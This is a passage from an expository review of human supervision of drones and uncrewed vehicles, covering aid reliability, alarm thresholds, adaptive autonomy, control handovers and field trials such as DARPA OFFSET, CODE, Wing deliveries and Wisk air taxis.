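They also found that only two of the 12 studies showed any harm. The same research group had produced both, with very similar tasks. Without those two studies, there would be no crossover to estimate.

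One of the two studies is the most relevant here because its participants operated simulated UAVs. They did 0.4 to 0.8 standard deviations worse with an aid that was right 64 per cent of the time than with no aid, and no better with one that was right 80 per cent of the time. Rein and colleagues' line predicts an improvement of about one standard deviation at 80 per cent. So a reliability of 0.70 is a poor rule for UAVs, and an aid for a busy UAV operator may need to be much more reliable than that. In some simple visual search tasks, however, an aid that was right 67 per cent of the time helped a great deal.

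The word "reliability" can also mislead, because it covers every correct response, including the times when an alarm correctly stays silent. Rein and colleagues list an aid that was right 95 per cent of the time but detected only 40 per cent of the signals. They then rated a real system that warns air traffic controllers when two aircraft may come too close. Its reliability was above the whole confidence interval for the crossover when they counted all its correct silences, and below the whole interval when they counted none. A supplier who promises "90 per cent reliability" should have to explain what that figure includes.

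People do not adjust perfectly to an aid's quality. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, note that people may keep depending on an aid after its reliability drops below about 0.75, even if they would do better to ignore it. People can also use a good aid too little. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, participants had an aid that would be right about 93 per cent of the time if it had no bias and signals were as common as non-signals. The aid also displayed its degree of certainty. Participants used it so little that their results were close to those of the least efficient strategies in the comparison. Pairs of people working together combined their judgements much more efficiently.

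### False alarms and misses

Two equally reliable aids can make opposite mistakes, one by reporting things that are not there (false alarms) and the other by failing to report things that are (misses). Wickens, Dixon and Johnson (2006), in *Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, point out that designers can change the balance between the two by setting the alarm's threshold. A lower threshold catches more signals but produces more false alarms.

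Suppose a UAV takes 1,000 pictures of a flooded town, and ten show a stranded person. An operator needs 20 seconds to check each alarm.

| Threshold | People found | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true | Reliability | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9 of 10 | 51 | 15% | 94.8% | 20 minutes |
| High | 7 of 10 | 13 | 35% | 98.4% | 6 minutes 40 seconds |

The high threshold is more reliable and saves more than 13 minutes, but it leaves two more people on their roofs. Software that never raised an alarm would be right 99 per cent of the time but find nobody. The low threshold is better for this search, although five out of six of its alarms are false.

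Missing a thistle in the beet field does little harm, because the drone can spray it next week. The harm from a false alarm depends on the level of autonomy. If the software mistakes a patch of beets for thistles, the operator only has to glance at the patch under consent, but under exception the beets are lost unless the operator intervenes. A farm that switches from consent to exception should therefore also raise the threshold for classifying a plant as a thistle.

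The type of error an aid makes also affects how people behave. In a simulated flying task by Dixon and Wickens, an aid with many false alarms worsened the monitoring it was supposed to support, while an aid with many misses worsened participants' performance on their other tasks. This makes sense if people respond less readily to an alarm that is often false, and keep checking for themselves when an alarm often misses events.

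It is less clear whether false alarms or misses do more harm. In one experiment with aids that were right 60 per cent of the time, false alarms lowered performance by more than two standard deviations, while the effect of misses ranged from a loss of one standard deviation to a small gain, according to Rein and colleagues' figures. Yet Wickens and Colcombe found that student pilots did better with an alert that gave four false alarms for every miss than with one that gave equal numbers. Gérard and Manzey (2010) also found people more sensitive to misses. When the share of true alarms fell from 90 to 70 per cent, participants became about a quarter less willing to follow alarms unchecked. Their trust in the aid's silence fell by about as much when the share of correct silences dropped only from 98 to 93 per cent. These results do not support a general ranking of the two errors, so designers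 have to test the alarm threshold on the operator's whole job.

### Choosing function by function

Parasuraman and colleagues proposed a design procedure along with their four stages of automation. The designer chooses a provisional level for each stage and then considers how it would affect the operator. *Designing automation for human use* lists four primary criteria: workload, situation awareness, complacency and loss of skill. The designer replaces any level that does badly on these, then checks the remaining levels against secondary criteria, such as reliability, the risks of a wrong decision or action, and how easily the parts of the system fit together. The designer repeats these steps and may end up with a range of acceptable levels.

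The procedure's main strength is that it makes designers consider the operator before the hardware is finished. But it doesn't specify how much situation awareness a given reduction in workload is worth. *Designing automation for human use* calls for combining such qualitative criteria with quantitative models. A break-even calculation is a very simple model, but it at least requires the farm to state what a mistake costs.

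The FAA's *Automation*, part of a design standard, is stricter. It allows designers to automate a function only if this improves the system's performance without reducing human involvement, situation awareness or performance. Taken literally, this would prohibit autopilots, which are meant to reduce the pilot's involvement in steering. The rule is more useful as a requirement that designers justify each loss of involvement.

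A workable procedure starts with a list of the vehicle's functions and takes them one at a time. For each, the designer asks whether anyone can undo a wrong action, how soon somebody has to act, how reliable the software is in the worst expected conditions, and whether the operator could recover if it failed. The beet farm might reach these answers:

| Function | Consequence of a mistake | Time to act | Choice |
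|---|---|---|---|
| Holding height above the crop | A crash | Less than a second | Fully automatic, since no operator could react in time |
| Flying home on a low battery | A few minutes' lost work | A minute or more | Act, then report |
| Marking possible thistles | A wasted glance, as long as the drone does not spray | No deadline | Fully automatic |
| Spraying in the middle of the field | Some dead beets | The drone can hover | Exception in clear weather |
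| Spraying beside a stream | Herbicide in the water | The drone can hover | Consent |

Spraying appears twice because its consequences depend on where it happens. Beside the stream, waiting for approval uses only a little battery charge, while nobody can take herbicide out of the water. A failure to hold height is also irreversible, but asking for approval would be useless there, so the farm needs software that it has tested thoroughly and a drone that lands by itself if a sensor fails.

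The hardest functions are urgent and irreversible, and their software is not reliable enough to act alone. No level of autonomy solves this problem, but changing the vehicle or the mission might. A drone that can hover for a minute gives the operator time to approve an action, which a fixed-wing aircraft passing overhead does not. If the farm cannot gain time, it can leave that strip of the field to someone with a knapsack sprayer.

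The farm should choose the number of drones last, after the levels of autonomy. It can add one drone at a time and record the correct sprayings, mistakes and delays, stopping when another drone adds less than it costs. During these trials, it should occasionally insert a wrong patch to see whether the operator vetoes it, and on another day switch off the thistle marks without warning. It must also repeat the trials in fog. If a mistake costs as much as five correct sprayings earn, and the drones cost almost nothing to run, then by the earlier figures management by exception is the better choice on a clear day and management by consent on a foggy one.

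## Changing the level of autonomy during a mission

At the beet farm, management by exception was the better choice on a clear day and management by consent on a foggy one, but fog can roll in halfway through a flight. Hussein and Abbass argue that a fixed level of autonomy is too rigid for such changes and can, in the long run, make operators complacent and let their skills fade.

The farm could switch its drones from exception to consent when the fog arrives. But one operator can supervise eight drones under exception and only four under consent, so four would have to land. A farm that plans to change levels during a flight must also plan what the surplus drones will do.

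### Who changes the level

In an adaptive system, software changes the level. At the farm, software could switch the drones to consent when a sensor detects a drop in visibility. In an adaptable system, the operator changes the level. *What to Automate* (2013) gives the example of an aircraft autopilot, which lets the pilot adjust the level of automation at any time. In a mixed-initiative system, the operator and the software share the decision, and either may propose a change.

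An adaptable system requires the operator to decide when to change the level of autonomy, and operators have the least time for this when they most need help. An adaptive system removes that work but lets the software decide how much the operator controls. Hussein and Abbass describe a mixed-initiative compromise in which the software changes the level when time is very short and the operator changes it otherwise.

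Management by consent and management by exception can also apply to changes in the level of autonomy. Guidelines from Raja Parasuraman's research group, which Chen and colleagues reproduce, recommend starting with one of these so that the operator keeps authority. The software can carry out specific safety responses without permission.

The direction of the change matters too. If the farm's software needs the operator's permission to switch to consent and the operator misses the request, the drones keep spraying in the fog unless the operator vetoes it. It would be safer to let the software switch to a more cautious level by itself, but require the operator's approval to switch back.

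### What can trigger a change

*Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009) lists four kinds of trigger for adaptive automation: critical events, measured performance, physiological signals and models of the operator. Designers can also combine these triggers.

The simplest trigger for a change in autonomy is an event, such as the arrival of fog or the appearance of a threat. When it occurs, the software takes over a task that the designers chose in advance. But the designers have to foresee the event, and the trigger doesn't depend on how well the operator is coping. A model of the operator can predict trouble from the mission plan, for instance when four UAVs will reach their targets in the same minute, but it doesn't account for differences between operators.

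Measured performance, such as slow answers or missed changes on a map, can reveal trouble that nobody foresaw, but by then the operator is already making mistakes. Designers would rather detect a high workload before performance drops, but *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* notes that it remains hard to define concretely when workload is "too high or too low".

Physiological signals can provide an estimate of workload without interrupting the operator. *Eye tracking analysis to assess the mental load*, a review of research on UAV operators, reports that gaze patterns can help identify moments of high workload and sources of distraction. Rauffet (2021), in *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, combines physiological and behavioural data to classify workload. Other researchers use electroencephalography (EEG), which measures electrical activity in the brain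 through sensors on the scalp. In one experiment that Chen and colleagues review, workload estimates from EEG were correct about 70 per cent of the time. A scheduler used these estimates to tell participants which message to deal with next, which improved their performance, though they temporarily lost track of low-priority messages.

Wilson and Russell combined several physiological signals and found that people performed better with adaptive help than when working manually. They performed better still when the program weighted the signals according to each person's past performance. But none of the three main physiological studies that Chen and colleagues discuss showed that adaptive help was better than constant help. In one of them, by Mikulka and colleagues, participants whose task changed without regard to their EEG performed as well as those whose EEG controlled the changes.

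### Thresholds

An adaptive system needs a threshold at which it changes the level of autonomy, and a badly chosen threshold can make it switch back and forth. Suppose an operator watching for forest fires is busy 75 per cent of the time when checking every hot spot, and 60 per cent when software filters out the harmless ones. The station turns the filter on when the operator is busy more than 70 per cent of the time and off when the figure is lower. Turning the filter on lowers the figure to 60 per cent, so the station turns it off. The figure then returns to 75 per cent, and the station turns the filter on again. If the station checks once a minute, the operator's job changes every minute with no change in the fires.

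The remedy is to use two thresholds, with a gap larger than the effect of the help. The filter reduces the share of time the operator is busy by 15 percentage points. If it turns on when that share is above 70 per cent and off when it is below 50, the share stays below 65 per cent after the filter turns off, which is too low to turn it straight back on. Turning it off below 65 per cent would not work, because the filter alone brings the figure down to 60.

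Averaging the measurements over several minutes also prevents needless switching, but a sudden rush of work may then be over before the level of autonomy rises. In Mikulka and colleagues' experiment, about 15 seconds between changes was enough for people to adjust. Their participants had a simple monitoring task, and a UAV operator who has to work out what several aircraft have been doing may need longer.

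Even a well-timed change can surprise the operator. If the operator doesn't notice that the filter has switched off, they may mistake a screen full of hot spots for an outbreak of fires. Researchers call this a mode error. Ruff and Calhoun warn that changing the level to relieve an overloaded operator, or to keep a complacent one alert, can do more harm than good if it causes such confusion. The station should therefore announce each change and keep the current setting visible.

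### Adaptive help for air and ground vehicles

Parasuraman and colleagues tested adaptive help in five-minute simulated reconnaissance missions in which each participant supervised one UAV and one ground vehicle. In the main experiment, the UAV found 20 possible targets per mission, and the participant had six seconds to identify each. The ground vehicle stopped seven times and waited for instructions. The participant also had to acknowledge radio calls and answer questions about the situation. Eight times per mission, a symbol on the map jumped to a new position, and the participant had to press a key when they noticed.

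In a preliminary experiment, 16 people noticed 35 per cent of the jumps that happened while they were identifying the UAV's targets. When the ground vehicle's status bar flashed at the same moment, they noticed only 13 per cent.

The main experiment, also with 16 people, compared three conditions that Parasuraman and colleagues call manual, static and adaptive. In the manual condition, participants identified all the targets by hand. In the static condition, they received software halfway through the mission that identified targets for them. In the adaptive condition, they received the software at that point only if they had noticed fewer than half of the first four jumps.

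Participants noticed more changes, had better situation awareness and reported a lower workload with either static or adaptive automation than when they worked by hand. Change detection and workload improved significantly more with adaptive automation than with static automation.

However, the difference between adaptive and static help is hard to explain. Each participant completed four missions in the adaptive condition, and the software came on in 60 of the 64 missions. In those 60, participants received the same help at the same point in the mission as in the static condition. Excluding the participants who did not receive it did not change the results, so better timing cannot explain the advantage. The experiment is good evidence that the software helped, but weak evidence that adapting it to the operator made a difference.

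Four jumps are also too few to measure an individual's performance. If each jump is independent of the others, an operator who notices 60 per cent of jumps on average has an 18 per cent chance of noticing at most one in four and receiving help. An operator who notices only 40 per cent has a 52 per cent chance of noticing at least two and receiving none. A longer test would reduce these errors, but the operator would wait longer for help.

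### The Air Force's ALOA experiments

*Adaptive Levels of Autonomy (ALOA) for UAV Supervisory Control* (2005) describes a test bed that simulates a control station for several UAVs. The test bed offers several levels of autonomy, from manual to fully autonomous, for each of four tasks: assigning jobs to aircraft, planning routes, analysing images and controlling weapons. The US Air Force later used ALOA for the experiments with similar and mixed levels described earlier, and then for a series of experiments on adaptive control.

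In the first adaptive experiment, the software changed the level of automation for image analysis according to the participant's performance on five types of task. Ruff and Calhoun report that participants did better on the images and on other tasks than when the level stayed fixed, and that they preferred the adaptive version. But the level rose more often than it fell. They suggest that automation improved performance at the high level, which made the criteria for lowering the level harder to meet. Participants therefore tended to stay at the high level, where complacency was most likely.

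The researchers then made it easier for the level of autonomy to fall than to rise. This kept the level lower, and participants still analysed images faster and more accurately than with a fixed level.

A third experiment tested whether the timing of the changes mattered. In one group, the level of autonomy changed in response to performance. In the other, it changed at set intervals, with a frequency taken from an earlier adaptive experiment. The groups did not differ significantly in performance, but with only 24 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest difference. The level also changed more often in the first group. Still, changing the level may help mainly by keeping people alert.

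An older flight simulation by Parasuraman and colleagues fits this explanation. Chen and colleagues report that participants in that study monitored their instruments better after a period of manual control in the middle of a 90-minute session than with the automation on throughout. It made little difference whether a model or the participant's own errors triggered the manual period. An employer might therefore get some of the benefit by scheduling short periods of manual work, without sensors or thresholds to trigger them.

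The Air Force also compared adaptive with adaptable control. In the adaptable condition, participants could change the level of image analysis whenever they liked. They detected changes slightly better than in the adaptive condition, perhaps because choosing the level kept them involved. But they took slightly longer to analyse images, possibly because they had one more decision to make.

Highly extraverted participants tended to choose the highest level, management by exception, while less extraverted ones tended to choose management by consent. With an adaptable system, two operators at the beet farm could therefore use different levels in the same fog. The farm could limit this by letting operators switch from the standard level only to a more cautious one.

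Hardin and Goodrich compared all three ways of changing the level of autonomy in a simulated search for targets. Chen and colleagues report that the best overall performance came from a mixed-initiative system, in which the operator and the robots decided the level jointly. Hardin and Goodrich caution that such a system requires robots that can continue without waiting for commands, an operator who can manage several robots efficiently, and that each side have abilities the other lacks. If both have the same weakness, such as poor sight in fog, neither is likely to propose the right change.

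### Calling a play

An adaptable system is less work if the operator can change many settings with one command. Chris Miller and Raja Parasuraman developed this idea as Playbook, named after a sports team's shared book of prepared moves. The operator calls a named plan, specifies the details that matter and leaves the rest to the vehicles. In *Designing flexible interaction between humans and automation*, Miller and Parasuraman explain that the supervisor and the machines must share a hierarchical model of the task, so that the supervisor can delegate all of it or only parts. They redefine a level of automation as a pattern of roles and authorizations for particular tasks.

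Suppose a coastguard operator has three UAVs and a report of an empty kayak. The operator draws a rectangle of three by two kilometres on the map and calls the "search" play, which divides it into three strips, each one kilometre wide and two kilometres long. With flight lines 100 metres apart, each UAV makes ten passes and flies about 21 kilometres, including turns, which takes 23 minutes at 15 metres per second. Entering the same routes by hand would mean marking 60 points, which would take five minutes at five seconds per point.

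| Part of the search | The operator fixes | The vehicles work out |
|---|---|---|
| Cover the area | The rectangle and the spacing of the lines | Who takes which strip, and the routes |
| Inspect a possible swimmer | Approval before any descent | Which UAV is nearest and how it should approach |
| Stay safe | The battery reserve | Separate heights, and when each UAV must return |

The operator now worries that a head in the water is too small to see and halves the spacing to 50 metres. Each UAV would then need about 45 minutes, but its battery lasts only 40. A good play compares flight time with battery life before takeoff and offers alternatives, such as a smaller rectangle or a fourth UAV.

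The operator can also change the level of autonomy for only one part of the search. When a UAV marks an orange patch, the operator takes control of its camera and flight path while the other two UAVs continue searching. If that UAV has to stay at the patch, the operator can tell the other two to divide the rest of its strip between them.

Parasuraman, Galster, Miller and colleagues tested delegation in RoboFlag, a simulated game of capture the flag in which a person directs a team of robots. *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (2005) reports that a delegation interface improved the joint performance of the person and the robots. Chen and colleagues review later RoboFlag work by Furukawa, in which people supervised the robots better with a display that showed the team's attacking and defending functions graphically. Such a display could help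 an operator decide which play to call. However, a designer can foresee most of the plays a game needs because its rules are fixed and its aim is clear, whereas a coastguard will eventually face a situation for which nobody has written a play.

The US Air Force developed a similar interface called FLEX-IT, with control modes ranging from stick and throttle to spoken plays. Ruff and Calhoun report that 19 UAV operators who saw a demonstration found it promising. One intermediate mode, the "noodle", lets the operator use the stick to draw a bendable line ahead of the aircraft, which then follows it. Drawing a path typically took less than a minute, and the researchers estimated that the mode saved 90 per cent of the attention needed to fly the same path by hand. That estimate assumes the operator can safely look away while the aircraft follows the line.

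### Handing over control

Control passes between a person and a computer when the coastguard operator takes over a UAV or its software requests help. Little has been published on how to do this well. *Understanding the human factors challenge of handover between levels of automation* (Grindley, Parnell and colleagues, 2025) is a systematic review about uncrewed aircraft that includes 52 of the 188 publications examined. To find that many, the reviewers also drew on crewed flight, healthcare, shipping, robotics and air traffic control. The publications proposed changes to displays, training, automation and the organisation of work, but Grindley and colleagues conclude that the benefits for uncrewed aircraft are still poorly understood.

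When control passes between the autopilot and the operator, the system must track which one has it, and the operator must know. If the autopilot disengages before the operator is ready, nobody is flying the aircraft. If both send commands, the commands may conflict. A sensible rule is for the autopilot to keep control until the operator confirms the takeover, unless a fault has left it unable to fly the aircraft.

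*FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) presents a mixed-reality display for supervising drones that inspect buildings. To make clear which drone is under manual control, the display gives it a yellow marker on both the three-dimensional model and the flat map, and two text panels show its status as "Manual". The operator can fly only one drone by hand at a time, while the others continue by themselves, avoid route conflicts, and hold position or return home if they have a serious problem.

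The person taking control must also know what has happened. Grindley, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding automation surprise*, interviewed nine pilots of medium and large UAVs. Each pilot described one occasion when they had stepped in and one when the system had called for intervention. Four of the nine calls concerned a failed air data sensor, which measures airspeed. The pilots often described trying to diagnose such faults while deciding what to do. The most common topic was what the displays showed.

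Three of the nine pilots stepped in because they noticed a fault the system had not yet reported. Operators who look at an aircraft only when the system alerts them would miss such faults. The interviewers asked pilots to describe events that had not ended badly, so the interviews show what helped pilots recover but not how often pilots fail to recover.

*The Design of Informative Take-Over Requests for Semi-Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (2024) points out that a drone's request for help often has to convey more than a car's, because the problem and its possible solutions are more complex. The request may also have to make sense to someone with little training. The study therefore combines spoken language with icons. For a failed airspeed sensor, a useful request would name the fault, describe what the autopilot is doing about it, and give the time left before someone must act.

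An operator who has been busy elsewhere also needs to catch up on what they missed. Chen and colleagues review an experiment in which people monitored about 50 aircraft on a map and were interrupted for up to two minutes. A text list of changes, linked to the map, helped them resume better than a video replay, which was worse than no aid. In another experiment, however, a replay at ten times normal speed, which covers two minutes in 12 seconds, did help.

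Research on automated cars distinguishes takeover time, which is how long a person needs to take control, from the time budget, which is how long the situation allows. There is more of this research than there is on unmanned vehicles, and *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) analyses 100 articles. But a driver is already in the car, while a UAV operator first has to find out where the aircraft is and what is around it.

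Suppose a UAV's airspeed sensor fails and its autopilot can fly safely for another 60 seconds. The operator takes 5 seconds to notice the takeover request, 15 to find the aircraft on the map and look through its camera, 20 to diagnose the fault and 5 to take control. That leaves 15 seconds. An operator who presses the takeover button after 10 seconds appears much faster, but has taken control without knowing what is wrong. Tests should therefore measure how long it takes to make the aircraft safe again, as well as how quickly the operator responds. If the operator supervises other UAVs, the tests should also measure how long those wait.

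A slightly slower handover can lead to better decisions. Ruff and Calhoun describe an aid for switching between the cameras of two UAVs. The view rises from the first aircraft, shows the area around the second from above and then descends to the second's camera, rather than cutting straight to it. In the automatic version this takes 7.5 seconds. Such transitions helped participants decide where to point the second camera, and the results supported letting them control the overview themselves.

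Xu and colleagues found that a transition can also narrow the operator's attention too much. Their early prototypes automatically centred, rotated and enlarged the model around a selected drone and then followed the drone. This sped up the switch to manual control, but pilots said it disrupted their awareness of the wider mission, so the final version zooms more gently.

Handing control back to the autopilot needs the same care. If a pilot steers a UAV around a squall and then switches the autopilot on, the aircraft may turn back towards its old route and into the squall. The station can prevent this by drawing the route the autopilot would follow and waiting for the pilot to accept it.

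## Supervising fleets and swarms in the field

A pilot who steers one UAV around a squall by hand has little attention left for the rest of the fleet. The other aircraft can continue their separate jobs, follow a single order as a group, or be handed to a colleague, and each option requires a different kind of supervision.

In 1:N operation, one person supervises N vehicles that each have their own job. In swarm command, one person gives an order to a group, and software decides which vehicle does what. In m:N operation, a team of m people shares N vehicles and can pass them from one person to another. Suppose twelve UAVs are looking for survivors in a flooded valley:

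| Arrangement | What the supervisor sees | What the supervisor decides | What takes up attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:N | Twelve routes, batteries and alerts | What each UAV should do next | Requests from each UAV |
| Swarm command | A map of the valley that shows which parts the swarm has searched | Where to search, and when to move on | Orders that the software cannot carry out as given |
| m:N | The same as in 1:N, plus who is responsible for each UAV | Which UAVs to take over or give away | Handovers, and catching up on unfamiliar UAVs |

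Fan-out describes 1:N operation because it assumes that every vehicle needs individual attention. Real systems often mix 1:N operation with other arrangements, so the number of vehicles per person means little without the number of decisions each vehicle requires.

### One commander and a hundred robots

The most detailed field measurements of swarm command come from OFFSET (Offensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a programme of the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. Its teams sent small ground robots and multicopters into mock towns on army training grounds to gather intelligence and secure targets. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) reports on one team's final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, and concludes that a single human can. According to *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023), the team had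 44 ground robots and 139 multicopters. It had designed its system for one operator to control up to 250 vehicles and had hoped to bring at least that many.

The commander worked indoors, out of sight of the swarm, and wore a virtual-reality headset that displayed a miniature model of the town. Icons showed each vehicle's battery, radio link and current task. The commander started the phases of a plan the team had written beforehand and added orders, such as to survey a particular building. Software could then choose nearby vehicles with suitable cameras, and each vehicle planned its own route. Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* compares the commander to a quarterback who picks a play and makes small adjustments, much as in Miller and Parasuraman's Playbook.

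Two commanders took turns controlling the swarm. During 12 of the team's 20 shifts, the researchers recorded signals such as heart rate, breathing, posture and voice. A program used these signals to estimate the commander's workload every five seconds on a scale from 0 to 100, where 60 or more counted as overload. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (3.1 per cent) were in the overload range, or about half an hour in 17 hours. Adams and colleagues give 3.2 per cent, apparently because they divided by the number of normal estimates. Overload occurred in eight of the 12 shifts, and the longest spell lasted four minutes and 15 seconds. A multicopter flying at 10 metres per second would cover more than 2.5 kilometres in that time, so the swarm's ability to continue without the commander matters more than the low overall rate of overload suggests.

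The number of vehicles was a poor guide to when overload happened:

| Shift in November 2021 | Vehicles available | Estimates in the overload range |
|---|---|---|
| 11th, 3 p.m. | 26 virtual | 9.5% |
| 12th, morning | 55 real, 25 virtual | 3.3% |
| 13th, afternoon | 74 real, 20 virtual | 2.2% |
| 16th, morning | 91 real, 30 virtual | 7.7% |
| 17th, 2 p.m. | 31 real | 0% |
| 18th, afternoon, with two commanders | 140 real, 50 virtual | 0% for the one commander with sensors |

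The shift with the highest share of overload had only 26 vehicles, all simulated. Visitors came on the morning of the 16th, and the team tried to keep as many vehicles moving as possible. During the 35 minutes the visitors watched, 16 per cent of the estimates were in the overload range, compared with 5 per cent afterwards. When vehicles blocked each other's paths, the commander normally waited for them to clear the blockage on their own. With visitors watching, the commander intervened sooner and so issued more orders.

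Choosing individual vehicles was particularly demanding. In one early shift with both real and simulated aircraft, the software assigned orders to either kind, so one commander had to pick out the simulated ones by hand, knowing that a mistake could launch a real aircraft near the safety crew. The same commander described "flying blind" when position reports arrived at least half a minute late. The longest spell of overload came on a windy day when the radio network kept failing. It began while no real aircraft were carrying out orders and the commander was trying to get the system to work.

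These results suggest that swarm command saves work only while the software can take an order for the group and choose which vehicles carry it out. When it can't, the commander has to supervise the vehicles individually, and there are far more of them than anyone would assign to a 1:N operator.

The study has several weaknesses. Both commanders had helped develop the system and had worked on the project for four years. The headset had no eye tracker, so the researchers filled in visual workload with an average from a model of a person supervising a single UAV. Because the task is largely visual, this could hide some peaks in workload. The noise meter also failed repeatedly. Stress, by contrast, seems to have inflated the estimates of physical workload, so some of the overload may have been nervousness. The paper reports that the commanders completed their missions, but it doesn't compare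 their results with those of a smaller swarm or a larger team.

The commander also had help from people who changed batteries, watched for hazards in the field, kept the network running and requested particular tasks. Nobody had to interpret much video, because coded tags represented the enemies, civilians and explosives, and simple software could identify them. The team had tried live video in earlier exercises and found it of little use outdoors, because the pictures were poor and the links unreliable. A real search would need either much better recognition software or more people to study images, work that occupied about 160 analysts on each Global Hawk patrol.

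Another OFFSET team divided the task among several people. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes a commander who used the display only to follow the situation, an operator who gave the swarm its orders with a mouse, and an engineer who monitored the vehicles' health. A swarm with "one commander" may therefore still have several people running it. The team's ground robots could not position themselves accurately enough to enter buildings, so the team mostly took part in the opening reconnaissance.

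### Aircraft that continue without a link

OFFSET's vehicles sometimes lost contact because buildings blocked the signal. Another DARPA programme, CODE (Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment), focused on loss of contact. Its software was meant to let one person command several aircraft, and the aircraft continue as a team when an enemy jammed their radio links and satellite navigation.

DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) describes three weeks of tests in Arizona with up to six real and 24 virtual aircraft. A human mission commander gave the aircraft objectives, and they divided the work, searched for targets and simulated attacks on them, including some that appeared unexpectedly. When communications failed, they kept to the commander's plan without live human direction. In the final demonstration, in February 2019, six Tigershark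 UAVs flew with up to 14 virtual aircraft. According to DARPA (2019), the procedures of the time required at least one operator per UAV, and an aircraft that lost its link would fall back on its last programmed mission.

The commander of a team of unmanned aircraft sees them on a map and sets their objectives and limits. Once the communications link fails, the commander's only remaining control is the limits set beforehand. This may be acceptable for a search, since the aircraft can report what they found when they come back into range. It is much harder to accept for an attack on a target that appears after the link has failed, because no person has selected that target.

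DARPA's own accounts of the demonstrations give no figures for the commander's workload, the number of mistakes or the share of missions that failed. The Tigersharks also had only about a tenth of the speed and performance of the aircraft DARPA had in mind, although the agency scaled the simulated threats to match. CODE therefore provides good evidence that the software could coordinate a small group of real aircraft, but little evidence of how many a person could supervise well.

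### Delivery drones over Dallas

Delivery drones, by contrast, have reliable links and make nearly identical flights. *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024) describes how Oregon State University and the delivery company Wing tested whether Wing's pilots could supervise more drones without losing track of events. Six of the pilots worked in a simulator of the company's system that covered a 37-by-20-mile area around Dallas and Fort Worth.

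These pilots don't fly the drones or plan their routes. They can pause the system, which stops new departures while the drones in the air finish their deliveries, or order drones to land immediately. The study left out the landing order because pilots rarely use it. The pilots in the study therefore had essentially one decision, whether to pause, and they based it mainly on a display of nearby crewed aircraft and a weather report.

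Each pilot completed a one-hour session with about 30 drones in the air and then another with about 76, on average. In both sessions, one crewed aircraft came near the drones, later two did, and finally the weather turned bad enough that the pilot should have paused the system.

| Measure | Fewer drones | More drones |
|---|---|---|
| Average number in the air | 27 or 31, depending on the number of launch sites | 76 |
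| Workload estimated from sensors (60 or more is overload) | 28.5 or 29.4 | 29.2 |
| Workload predicted by a computer model | 77.8 | 91.8 |
| Correct answers to questions about the situation | 92.6% | 96.3% |
| Pilots who had still not dealt with the bad weather after more than five minutes | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 |

Adams and colleagues found that workload hardly changed when the number of drones more than doubled. This makes sense for this job, because checking crewed aircraft and weather takes the same time whether 30 or 76 drones are flying. If each drone needed individual help for 30 seconds once in 100 flight hours, 76 drones would need only 23 seconds of help per hour. But Adams and colleagues go too far when they say that their results "debunk" the theory that supervising more aircraft harms a pilot's performance. An operator whose drones each needed help every five minutes would be overwhelmed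 long before reaching 76.

The study's most worrying result is that in their first session, half of the pilots had still not responded to bad weather more than five minutes after the report changed. In a real operation, drones would have kept taking off into the wind. The high score for situation awareness hides this result because most of the questions were about periods when nothing needed to change, and the weather was the only event that required the pilots to act. They might have noticed it sooner at work, since in the study it appeared as a line of text on a slide, not in their usual tools. But their workload was low and they had plenty of time to look, so an alarm would have helped more than a smaller fleet.

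The pilots also did better with more drones, almost certainly because every pilot had the larger fleet second and by then knew that a weather change was coming. A fair test would have given half of them the larger fleet first. Another reason for caution is that the computer model predicted overload in every condition, while the sensor readings never came close to that level.

The 2024 report treats all this as a baseline. It describes a planned second phase that would vary factors the researchers expected to matter more, such as the size of the area, its geography and the density of drones, but gives no results for that phase.

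Inspecting buildings requires much more attention to each drone than delivery does. In a simulator, Xu and colleagues had six experienced pilots supervise 5, 10 or 15 drones with the FleetScape display. The pilots had to keep track of each drone's building surfaces, battery and warnings. They stayed well aware of the situation with five to ten drones, but with more, they increasingly waited for alerts and reacted to them. The difference between ten inspection drones and 76 delivery drones could therefore come from the tasks rather than from the pilots' skill or an error in either number.

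### Three air taxis and a radio

The supervisor of an air taxi must also talk to air traffic controllers by radio, a duty that grows with the number of aircraft. Wisk, a subsidiary of Boeing, is developing a four-seat air taxi with no pilot on board. It wants one person on the ground to supervise three aircraft, a ratio it considers essential to making the service affordable, according to AIN (2026).

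In July 2026 Wisk and NASA announced that they had simulated one ground operator supervising three autonomous aircraft. *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft* (Ryan, 2026) reports that they connected Wisk's laboratory to a NASA simulator of an airport control tower. The aircraft followed fixed instrument-flight routes between two airfields in the San Francisco Bay Area, among conventional traffic. Wisk's supervisors spoke directly to air traffic controllers, who used their existing procedures, both in routine flight and when something went wrong. The researchers measured how quickly the supervisors answered, how long tasks were delayed, how well the supervisors understood the situation and how they rated their workload.

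A supervisor can hold only one conversation at a time. If each aircraft needs a 15-second exchange with a controller every two minutes, three aircraft keep the supervisor talking or listening for 45 seconds out of every 120, which is manageable. But if one aircraft has an emergency that takes the supervisor's full attention for five minutes, the other two will need about five exchanges in that time. The controllers will have to wait unless a colleague answers for those two aircraft.

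The announcements give no numerical results. Aerospace America reports Wisk's conclusion, after four days of simulations, that one supervisor can safely manage three aircraft. Wisk (2026) calls the work a critical milestone. Wisk has a strong interest in that conclusion because its business plan depends on the ratio, so the response times and delays would be more informative than its conclusion. Until those are published, the simulations show that the two organisations can test the arrangement, but not how safe it is.

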